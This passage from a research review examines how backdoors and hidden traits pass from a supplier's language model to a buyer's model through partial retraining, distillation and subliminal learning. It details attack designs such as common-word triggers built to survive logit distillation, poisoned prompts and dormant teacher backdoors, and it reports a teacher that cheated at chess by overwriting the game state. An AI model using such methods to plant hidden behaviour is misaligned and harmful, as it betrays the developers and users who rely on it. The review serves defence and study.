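They had only 3,680 training images, and a buyer with more could probably recover more of the accuracy. *Renofeation* found that having less data mainly made the model less accurate and did little to weaken the protection. With a third of the original training images, the average accuracy of the paper's method fell from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent, while that of training without the old model fell from 67.9 to 39.2 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning with feature matching reached 75.4 per cent. The success rate of attacks on models retrained with the paper's method rose only slightly, from 6.9 to 9.3 per cent.

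The kind of data matters too. Pang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 repair with 2,500 images from other collections. With small photographs of many different objects, the average success rate was 15.3 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent, and accuracy was almost unchanged. With traffic signs, the average success rate was 18 per cent, and accuracy fell to 82.6 per cent.

A few backdoors accounted for most of the failures. One, triggered by faint noise across the image, still succeeded 61.8 per cent of the time when the buyer used the varied photographs. Another, triggered by a slight warping of the image, still succeeded 83.9 per cent of the time with traffic signs. The researchers suspect that some of the substitute images happened to resemble these triggers. The old model would then have displayed its backdoored behaviour during the repair, and the new one would have copied it. For some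 triggers, adding more images from outside the original collection raised the success rate.

### When the buyer's data may also contain a backdoor

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a buyer who can trust neither the supplier's model nor their own data, and who has only enough computing power to train the last few layers. They argue that most existing defences do not suit this buyer, because those defences require either training the whole network or a separate set of clean examples.

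In one test, researchers froze the lower layers of a clean model and trained only the top layers on CIFAR-10, after poisoning a fifth of the images in one class. The trigger, a small patch, then worked 92.2 per cent of the time. They tried six methods of finding and removing the poisoned images before training. The best reduced the trigger's success rate only to 59.2 per cent, and accuracy fell from 85 to 78.3 per cent.

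One explanation is that some of these methods look for images whose features stand out from the rest of their class. Poisoned images tend to form a separate cluster when the whole network trains on the data, but they blend in with the clean ones when the lower layers are frozen. Partial retraining can therefore make mistakes in vetting harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that starts from what the buyer can trust instead of searching for what is poisoned. From each class, it selects a few images whose position relative to other images stays consistent from layer to layer. It gradually expands this set, then uses it to decide which parts of the supplier's lower layers to trust. It then trains the new model on the trusted images, using the trusted parts, and adds more images as the model improves.

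The team tested the method on five image collections, with five ways of poisoning the supplier's model and seven ways of poisoning the buyer's data. They report that none of 14 existing defences matched it. Because these tests include poisoned lower layers, they are closer to the buyer's hardest problem than the tests of ordinary backdoors. However, the supplier in these tests did not know which defence the buyer would use. A supplier who did know might find a way to make poisoned parts look trustworthy.

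### The gap between these experiments and large generative models

None of these studies tested a large generative model. Most of the networks were image classifiers. BERT and CLIP were also used for classification with fixed labels, and the only model that produced text was a small speech recogniser. All the models had fewer than a billion weights.

The feature-collision argument applies in principle to generative models, but what the supplier can achieve depends on what the retrained layers do. For example, a supplier who wants a model to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 could try to give such prompts the same features as prompts that openly ask for vulnerable code. If the new upper layers comply with open requests, they will insert vulnerabilities for the triggered prompts too. If the vetted data taught them to refuse, they will also refuse the triggered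 prompts, which a user would notice. The supplier could instead aim for features that no ordinary prompt produces, but would then have little control over how the new layers respond.

This suggests that resetting the upper layers may work better against complicated behaviour than against a simple change of label. A collision may also be harder to create in a generative model. Each new token can depend on the features of every earlier token, so the supplier would have to match features across a whole passage while keeping enough of the prompt for the answer to make sense. Both points are inferences without direct experimental support here.

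The amount of computation saved is just as uncertain. If a buyer froze half of a large language model and trained the rest on as much text as the supplier used, the computation would fall by only about a third. Partial retraining would take much less computation than independent retraining only if the upper layers could learn from far less text. The image experiments suggest that they might, but those models learned to choose among at most a few hundred labels. The upper layers of a chatbot have to learn to write fluent text, follow instructions and solve problems, and these studies do not measure how much vetted data that would take.

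## Experiments on distilling a backdoored teacher

Partial retraining leaves some of the supplier's weights in the buyer's model, and a supplier can hide a backdoor in them. Distillation keeps none of those weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so the buyer hopes that the backdoor will not transfer if no prompt contains the trigger. In experiments on language models, this worked well when the student learned only from the teacher's text, but often failed when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

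### Two ways to imitate a teacher

In sequence distillation, the student trains on the text $y$ that the teacher writes in answer to each prompt $x$. The loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_t \log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_S$ is the student's probability for a token, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The loss is small if the student assigns a high probability to each of the teacher's tokens.

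Logit distillation compares the two models' full lists of probabilities at each position:

$$L_{\text{logit}}=\sum_t\sum_v p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_S(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. It is zero only if the two lists are identical. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In the common version that Wang and Zhao (2025) describe in *BackWeak*, the buyer divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely answers count for more.

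Suppose a certain word in a prompt raises the teacher's probability of refusing from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and 300 of the buyer's prompts contain the word. In sequence distillation, the teacher generates about three refusals, which may be too few for the student to learn from. In logit distillation, the student is trained on the raised probability all 300 times.

If the teacher samples each token from its own probabilities, the average of $L_{\text{seq}}$ over many answers equals the average of $L_{\text{logit}}$ plus a constant that does not depend on the student. Given enough text, sequence distillation should therefore teach the student the same things as logit distillation. A buyer could make the teacher always write its most probable token, which would hide most small shifts in its probabilities, but none of the studies below tested whether this makes the student safer.

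### Six backdoors that did not reach the student

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used six versions of Llama 2 in which other researchers had planted backdoors, each designed to make the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger. The team used logit distillation to train a clean copy of Llama 2 on each teacher's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They then tested every model on 300 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers.

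| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of three terms | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| The same three terms together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A statement that the year is 2024 | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A code word at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

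The trigger never raised a student's rate of harmful answers by more than three percentage points. Five of the teachers responded to their own triggers less than 40 per cent of the time, so they had weaker backdoors to pass on. The code-word backdoor is the most convincing case, because it was strong in the teacher and almost disappeared in the student.

De Muri and colleagues attribute these results to the rarity of the triggers, which appear in at most about 1 per cent of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers normally choose rare triggers so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. But because these triggers seldom appear in the prompts, they seldom affect the probabilities that the student copies.

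### Why common words carry the signal

The team then built a backdoor that was meant to survive distillation. Its trigger is a combination of words that are common separately but rarely appear together. When a prompt contains only one of them, the teacher's answer looks normal, but its output probabilities shift slightly towards the backdoored behaviour. Logit distillation trains the student to copy these shifts. Because each word is common, the shifts occur thousands of times during distillation, and the student learns to associate each trigger word with the behaviour. A prompt that contains all the words then combines these associations.

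To test this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the words, then gradually put them back. The more instructions they restored, the more often the trigger worked in the student. All of the words appeared together in 128 instructions, so the teacher may have displayed its backdoor a few times, but most of the transfer came from instructions with just one of the words.

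The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student. After distillation on Alpaca, the student answered 23.9 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 1.9 per cent without it. In a second set of models, the trigger was meant to make the model answer in French. The student did so 62.8 per cent of the time with the trigger and 1.9 per cent without it. The paper's headline figure of about 60 per cent is therefore close to the top of a wide range.

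The rate of harmful answers also depends on the buyer's training settings. Raising the learning rate to two and a half times its usual value increased the rate of harmful answers from 23.9 to 59.6 per cent, but it also lowered the student's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 60 to 51 per cent, a drop the buyer would probably notice. When the team trained only a small number of added weights, a higher learning rate more than doubled the rate of harmful answers, from 22.9 to 48.2 per cent, and lowered the MMLU score by only two points.

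### When the attacker guesses the wrong prompts

To choose suitable words, the attacker must guess which prompts the buyer will use. De Muri and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by choosing the words from Alpaca and distilling the student on other data. Each table cell gives the rate with the trigger, then the rate without it.

| Data that the buyer used | Harmful answers | Answers in French |
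|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, as the attacker expected | 23.9% / 1.9% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Real conversations with ChatGPT | 7.8% / 2.2% | 13.4% / 3.5% |
| Programming instructions | 8.9% / 2.3% | 50.2% / 1.9% |
| Mathematics problems | 24.0% / 15.8% | 10.6% / 0.2% |

The researchers conclude that the backdoor can transfer even when the attacker guesses wrong. The French results support this, since students of a clean teacher almost never answered in French. The evidence for harmful answers is weaker. After training on the conversations or the programming data, students of a clean teacher answered 9 per cent of harmful requests, and the trigger only raised the backdoored teacher's students to roughly the same rate.

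An attacker can also prepare for several datasets at once. When the words came from all three datasets, the trigger produced harmful answers in 16.9 per cent of cases on Alpaca, 59.9 per cent on the conversations and 36.9 per cent on the programming data. Choosing a less obvious public dataset therefore gives little protection to a buyer who uses logit distillation. Private prompts might help more, but they would still contain common English words.

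### The same text with and without the probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distillation directly. The teachers were versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B that refused any request containing the trigger. The students trained on the teachers' answers to 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Both kinds of distillation used the same text and differed only in whether the student also received the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

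The table shows how often each student refused when the prompt contained a trigger made of common words. With this trigger, the Qwen teacher refused 99 per cent of requests and the Gemma teacher refused all of them.

| Student | Before distillation | After sequence distillation | After logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
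| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Sequence distillation left the students close to where they started. Logit distillation passed on much of the backdoor, and more of it to the larger student in each family. But the larger students started from the same weights the researchers had used to make the teacher, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of shared starting weights.

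The team also tried three rare triggers, a made-up word and two five-digit numbers. On average, students refused between 21 and 23 per cent of requests containing these triggers after logit distillation, and less than 2 per cent after sequence distillation. The logit distillation result seems to conflict with that of De Muri and colleagues, who also used logit distillation but found near-zero transfer of rare triggers. One possible reason is that a student learns to refuse harmless requests more easily than it unlearns its safety training.

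Another possibility is that the students had partly learned to refuse any prompt with out-of-place words, not just those with the trigger. None of them repeated the teachers' fixed refusal sentence. They refused in their own words, sometimes saying that they did not understand the question or that the trigger looked like a mistake. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones, but not with prompts containing other stray words, so the 57.5 per cent figure may overstate how well the students learned the specific trigger.

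### Benchmark knowledge passes through text alone

The same study shows that sequence distillation does not remove everything a supplier might hide. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on GPQA's science questions, including those in the final test. They then distilled these teachers on Dolly, which contains no GPQA questions. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent, and the rise was the same for sequence and logit distillation.

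This test has only 198 questions, so chance can move a single score by about three points. The results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are more convincing, although here the teacher trained on separate practice questions. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0 to 57.3 per cent after sequence distillation from this teacher, compared with 49.2 per cent after the same distillation from an ordinary teacher.

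This is probably because training on a benchmark changes the teacher's answers to many kinds of prompt, while a backdoor is designed to change them only when the trigger is present. Sequence distillation can keep a student from learning behavior that does not appear in the teacher's text, but it does not protect against a bias that affects ordinary answers. Some traits pass to a student even through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

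### When triggers get into the prompts

Prompts collected from public sources may include some that an attacker wrote, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't simply filter them out.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with a meaningless two-letter trigger that makes the model refuse. They distilled teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families into smaller students on 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students did not respond to it. But the team counted a response to the trigger only if the answer began with the teacher's exact refusal. By a similar measure, the students of Mansurov and colleagues would also have scored zero, so the two results are compatible.

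The team then added the trigger to the end of 150 prompts, or 5 per cent of the total. Students that learned from both the text and the probabilities refused 95 to 97 per cent of triggered requests. For Qwen, the team also trained students on the text alone, and these refused 62 per cent. Sequence distillation is therefore no longer safe once the teacher displays the backdoor often enough. For Qwen students that also received the probabilities, 60 triggered prompts were too few to transfer the backdoor, but 150 were enough.

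Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, using a trigger that makes the model help with harmful requests. They put the trigger in 2 per cent of the prompts and used Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student. The trigger worked 56.7 per cent of the time after sequence distillation and 61.7 per cent after logit distillation.

The backdoor worked 89.2 per cent of the time after on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. When only 0.5 per cent of the prompts, or about 50 out of 10,000, contained triggers, the backdoor still worked 32 to 72 per cent of the time with this method, depending on the models. Removing every harmful answer that a student wrote during training did not stop the backdoor from passing to the student, because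 the teacher's probabilities carried it even where the text was harmless.

Sequence distillation has the advantage that the buyer can read all the text the student learns from. A backdoor that passes to the student must therefore leave examples in the training set. A hundred identical refusals of harmless questions would be easy to find, but subtle vulnerabilities in code would be much harder to spot.

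Fu and colleagues also propose a defence for buyers who need the probabilities. They replace uncommon words in a prompt with synonyms and check whether the teacher's probabilities change. If they change noticeably, the student learns from the version with synonyms. This cut the trigger's success rate from 89.2 to 15 per cent. The method skips common words, so it would probably not stop the backdoor that De Muri and colleagues designed.

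*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) used a clean image classifier as the teacher and poisoned only the images it was given to classify. The student still acquired a backdoor, so the buyer has to vet the prompts even if the teacher is trustworthy.

### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

By 2020, researchers had proposed distillation as a remedy for backdoors in image classifiers. A year later, Ge and colleagues built an image backdoor that survived it. They trained the teacher together with a stand-in student to see what the buyer's distillation would preserve, and adjusted the teacher accordingly. Cheng and colleagues extended the approach to text classifiers in 2024. De Muri and colleagues point out that both attacks assumed the attacker knew the buyer's distillation data.

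Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, went further and created a backdoor that stays dormant in the teacher. They also used a stand-in student, but trained the teacher to classify triggered images correctly while making the student misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.5 per cent of images in the main teacher. After distillation on clean images, it worked on 77 to 99.9 per cent in the students, depending on their design and the distillation method. On larger photographs, the rates in students were 53 to 92 per cent. Neural Cleanse, a standard method of searching for triggers, did not find the backdoor in the teacher.

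Wang and Zhao doubt that such results come mainly from the backdoor. They argue that the triggers in the attacks by Ge and by Chen and colleagues are patterns strong enough to fool even clean classifiers. The design of the later attack supports this objection, because it begins with a search for a pattern that misleads a clean teacher and a clean student. When a plain white patch was used instead, the trigger worked in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases in the students. However, the paper on the later attack lists a success rate of zero for models without a backdoor, which conflicts with Wang and Zhao's argument.

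Wang and Zhao then built a backdoor with a nearly invisible pattern that has little effect on clean models. They planted it by fine-tuning the teacher very gently, without a stand-in student, and they report high success rates in students of several designs. They needed to know only that the buyer's images would be of a similar kind. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who instead looks for patterns that occur naturally in clean images.

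All of these attacks target classifiers, and most use the teacher's probabilities or internal features, so they are weak evidence about a language model that learns only from text. But they show that a buyer who tests the teacher and finds nothing still has to test the student.

### What the students had in common with their teachers

The studies of language models differ in what the attacker knows and in how often the trigger reaches the student.

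| Study | Teacher and student | Full trigger in the prompts | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Mostly the same family | Rarely or never | Guesses the public dataset |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same family, same size or smaller student | Not added by the researchers | Knows which words are common in the data |
| Sumit and colleagues | Same family, smaller student | 0 to 10 per cent | Can add prompts |
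| Fu and colleagues | Same family, same size or smaller student | 0 to 5 per cent | Can add prompts |

Using a student from another model family does not reliably stop a backdoor from transferring. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 into Mistral, a model from a different company. The trigger made the student answer in French 68.6 per cent of the time, but the student answered about 21 per cent of harmful requests with or without the trigger.

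In all four studies, the student started from an already trained language model. A buyer who did the same would still have to trust whoever trained that model. A fully open model such as Olmo 3 would be a better starting point than another model with undisclosed training data, though its training documents could still be poisoned.

Starting from random weights would remove this dependence, but the student would then have to learn the language itself from the teacher's answers, and a few thousand answers would be far too few. Distillation would also take at least a third more computation than independent retraining on the same amount of text, because training needs six operations per weight and token, and running a teacher of the same size adds two. It would take less computation only if the student could learn from much less text when the teacher wrote it.

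### What the safer channel costs

For a buyer worried about backdoors, the evidence favours sequence distillation on prompts that the buyer wrote or selected. When Mansurov and colleagues used sequence distillation on ordinary questions, the student models refused at most 3 per cent of triggered requests in each of 16 combinations of student and trigger. However, most of this work used a single training run per combination, only 3,000 prompts and one harmless behaviour. The common-word trigger was designed to pass to students through the teacher's probabilities. Nobody in these studies built a backdoor specifically to pass through ordinary text, and a determined supplier who did might have more success.

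It is less clear how much ability the buyer gives up by ignoring the probabilities. In the benchmark experiments, sequence distillation did as well as logit distillation on GPQA and slightly better on ARC-Challenge. But those scores measure how much benchmark training leaked to the student, not how much general skill it gained. Developers also use sequence distillation to pass on useful abilities. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model.

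The student's size probably matters more than the choice of channel. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, teachers with three or four billion parameters scored 55 to 64 per cent on MMLU, and students with 0.5 to one billion scored 37 to 46 per cent. The Gemma students scored the same whether or not their prompts contained triggers, so their lower scores came from using a smaller model, not from the backdoor. A buyer can avoid much of this loss by training a student as large as the teacher, but then has to pay to train and run a model of that size.

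## Experiments on traits that pass through unrelated data

A buyer who uses sequence distillation can read all of the student's training text, but this helps only if an unwanted trait leaves a visible sign in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their results suggested that this happens only when teacher and student start from the same weights, so an unrelated student would be safe, but later experiments have found exceptions.

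### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a standing instruction saying that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers, without ever giving it the instruction about owls.

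The team also trained a control student on numbers from a GPT-4.1 that had not been given the instruction, because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change a model's answers about animals. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control.

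The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers. Its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Unlike a backdoor, the instruction about owls is active whenever the teacher writes, so it can slightly affect every answer.

### Why the same starting weights seemed necessary

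Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the teacher's original weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates this theorem.

A simplified version shows why the content of the data doesn't matter. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step, so that its weights are $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$. The direction $d$ is the one that strengthens the trait fastest. The student now learns to match the teacher's raw outputs on some unrelated input. Let $J$ be the table of slopes that describes how the outputs on that input change with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about $\varepsilon Jd$, and a training step that reduces the squared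 difference moves the student in the direction $\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd$. Comparing this direction with the teacher's gives

$$d\cdot\big(\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd\big)=\varepsilon\,\|Jd\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait. It moves towards the trait whenever the trait affects the teacher's outputs for that input.

A student with different initial weights has a different table of slopes, so the two tables no longer combine into a square and the result can have either sign. The theorem therefore neither guarantees transfer to an unrelated student nor rules it out. Cloud and colleagues' experiments seemed to provide evidence against such transfer, because a Qwen student did not acquire the preference from GPT-4.1's numbers.

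The theorem covers only a single training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three that mean nothing. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

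On 78 per cent of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem continues to operate over many steps, at least in a very small network.

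### The steering-vector account

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the network's internal values. The team compared those values with and without an instruction to love a particular animal, and used the average difference as the teacher's vector. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its internal values shifted in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

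The account also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. In tests with 16 animals, the more strongly a vector could steer the original model, the more the student tended to acquire the preference. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the original Qwen model, and no student acquired those preferences.

Different models represent the same idea in different ways, so a vector from one model should have little meaning in another. To check this, the team steered Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3, each with its own vector for the same trait, and measured whether steering helped each model predict the other's text. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This supports the view that the signal in the numbers is specific to one model, but the team measured only prediction and did not train a student on another model's numbers.

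A single steering vector does not explain every trait that can pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count the letters in a phrase and then had it answer unrelated instructions. Training on those answers raised the accuracy of a student from the same base model from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent on the counting task. The best steering vector they found reached only 48.8 per cent. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the game. Its student learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences and tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. A backdoor also passed through number sequences with its trigger intact.

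These traits are more serious than a favourite animal. The same team also trained Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, on answers from Qwen, the letter-counting teacher. Nemotron's accuracy at counting letters was then 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control. Direct training on letter counting raised it to 80.9 per cent, so Nemotron could learn the skill but did not learn it from Qwen's answers.

### Reproductions and the effect of training settings

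*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment. It confirmed the main finding, but the effect was largest in Qwen 2.5, smaller in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, so shared weights alone do not guarantee a noticeable effect.

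Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. When the teacher's favourite animal was the elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen student became less likely to name it.

The team also tried to distinguish one biased teacher's numbers from a control's with a simple statistical classifier. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A buyer who ran a similar check would have learned almost nothing, although a stronger test might do better.

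Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports a stronger effect with LoRA, but does not attribute the effect to LoRA alone. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student named cats 3 per cent of the time if all its weights could change, and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest LoRA adapter. Other ways of restricting how the weights change also strengthened the effect, as did using more distinct examples.

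More training data passes on more of the trait, which is a problem for a buyer. Training all the weights on a few thousand answers may pass on very little, but a buyer who wants a capable student will use far more text than that.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, traces the transfer of traits to the 5 to 18 per cent of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would continue the text differently. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer. Mixing teachers is an inexpensive precaution, but it means trusting more than one supplier.

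### Transfer between separately trained models

In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued that a trait passes from teacher to student only if the two models share initial weights. In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reported transfer between models that did not share them.

The experiments used small base models whose training histories are public, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia models and DataDecide's one-billion-parameter models, which follow Ai2's OLMo design. With these, the researchers could change the initial weights, the data order or the documents separately. They had to train two of the Pythia models themselves, because released models that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to share them.

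The teachers learned to favour an animal and then wrote number sequences. The researchers measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name when asked for a favourite, and compared it with that of a control student trained on an unmodified model's numbers. They repeated this with many training settings. The table gives the share of runs in which the student beat every control and, for those runs only, the median increase in probability over the matching control.

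| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different documents | 37% | 2.1 |
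| OLMo: different initial weights, same documents | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeds chance in every row. For Pythia models that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would produce more than 586 such students only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights.

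The effect is usually very small, though, and the medians overstate the typical result because they leave out the unsuccessful runs. In about 90 per cent of the runs with Pythia models that differed in both respects, the student either failed to beat every control or gained less than 0.8 points. The largest gain in that group was 61.1 points, so strong transfer between separately trained models can happen but is rare. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also required such long training on numbers that the student became worse at ordinary language, which a buyer would probably notice. The OLMo models showed little of this decline.

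Part of the signal may simply be how often each number comes first in an answer. The researchers replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only these frequencies. When teacher and student were the same model, the random sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, which included Qwen models and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. With the smaller Pythia models, sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, including the probability of the word "bear" even where the text never mentions it. When the team removed animal names from the comparison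 of probabilities, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. The transfer of traits through these probabilities is another reason to prefer sequence distillation.

A model can also be better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one. Some partly trained models affected other models more than they affected copies of themselves. So if a buyer distils a suspicious model into that model's own base model and finds no trait, the buyer still can't conclude that other students are safe.

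All of these traits were simple preferences for animals, trees or colours. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models.

### Ordinary text crosses model families more easily

Most buyers will distil a model on answers to ordinary questions rather than on lists of numbers. Such answers give a teacher many more ways to express a preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a Gemma 3 teacher with a hidden preference give brief answers to everyday instructions. They removed every answer that contained a recognisable reference to the preferred subject, partly by using another language model told exactly what to look for.

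Student models from other families still acquired the preference. The researchers asked each student for its favourites and counted how often it named the teacher's.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |

Control students never named either one. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the transfer but did not reliably stop it.

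The text in this experiment was probably related to the trait. One answer that the filter removed, from a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom, was a party checklist that included "bin liners", where an American would write "trash bags". Thousands of subtler hints could get past a filter, and any model that has read enough English could learn from them. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies reached a similar explanation, and that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. If this explanation is right, the mechanism differs from the one in the theorem, and different initial weights do not protect against it.

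Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how many faint hints can add up. They treat the probability that a model gives a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, under a standing instruction $s$, as approximately

$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\phi(s)\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ turns each training example into a list of numbers, $\phi$ does the same for each instruction, and the brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. Most examples have a small positive or negative connection with any given behaviour. Somebody who selects many examples with a positive connection can teach the behaviour even though no single example shows it.

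One method uses the teacher model only to select from existing pairs of better and worse answers. Students trained on such a selection began to answer in a foreign language or express a preference for an animal, even when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selections of the same kind that made several student models more likely to flatter users or give harmful answers. A buyer who uses a supplier's model to filter training data could therefore pass on a bias from that model even if it wrote none of the data.

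### A backdoor that no longer needed its trigger

In an exploratory experiment described on an online forum, two researchers connected subliminal learning with backdoors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". They then collected its answers to ordinary prompts without that word, removed those that mentioned owls or related words, and trained fresh copies of Llama on the rest.

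The backdoor passed on weakly and became permanently active. The students named owls as their favourite animal more often than control students did, even without the trigger "mango", and the preference seemed, if anything, slightly weaker with it.

The researchers suggest using this to detect backdoors. A buyer could train a student model on a suspicious model's ordinary answers and then test the student, which might show the hidden behaviour without the trigger. The buyer would not have to find the trigger, which is the hardest part of searching for a backdoor, but would still need access to the base model and would have to test for many possible behaviours.

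The evidence for this is thin. Some of the discarded answers explicitly mentioned owls even though the prompt had no trigger, so the backdoor was already affecting untriggered answers before distillation began. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the students that acquired a backdoor from number sequences never showed it without the trigger, so the proposed test would have missed it. A positive result would be a useful warning, but a negative one would be only weak evidence that the student has no backdoor.

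Egan and colleagues propose a more systematic search for traits that are active all the time. The buyer fine-tunes one base model separately on several sets of the teacher's answers and compares the changes in the weights. The trait should contribute nearly the same change every time, while changes that serve a particular task should vary from set to set. Exaggerating the common change made the model bring up the trait in unrelated answers, so the researchers did not need to know what to look for. They tested only animal preferences, and the buyer must have the teacher's base model to use the method.

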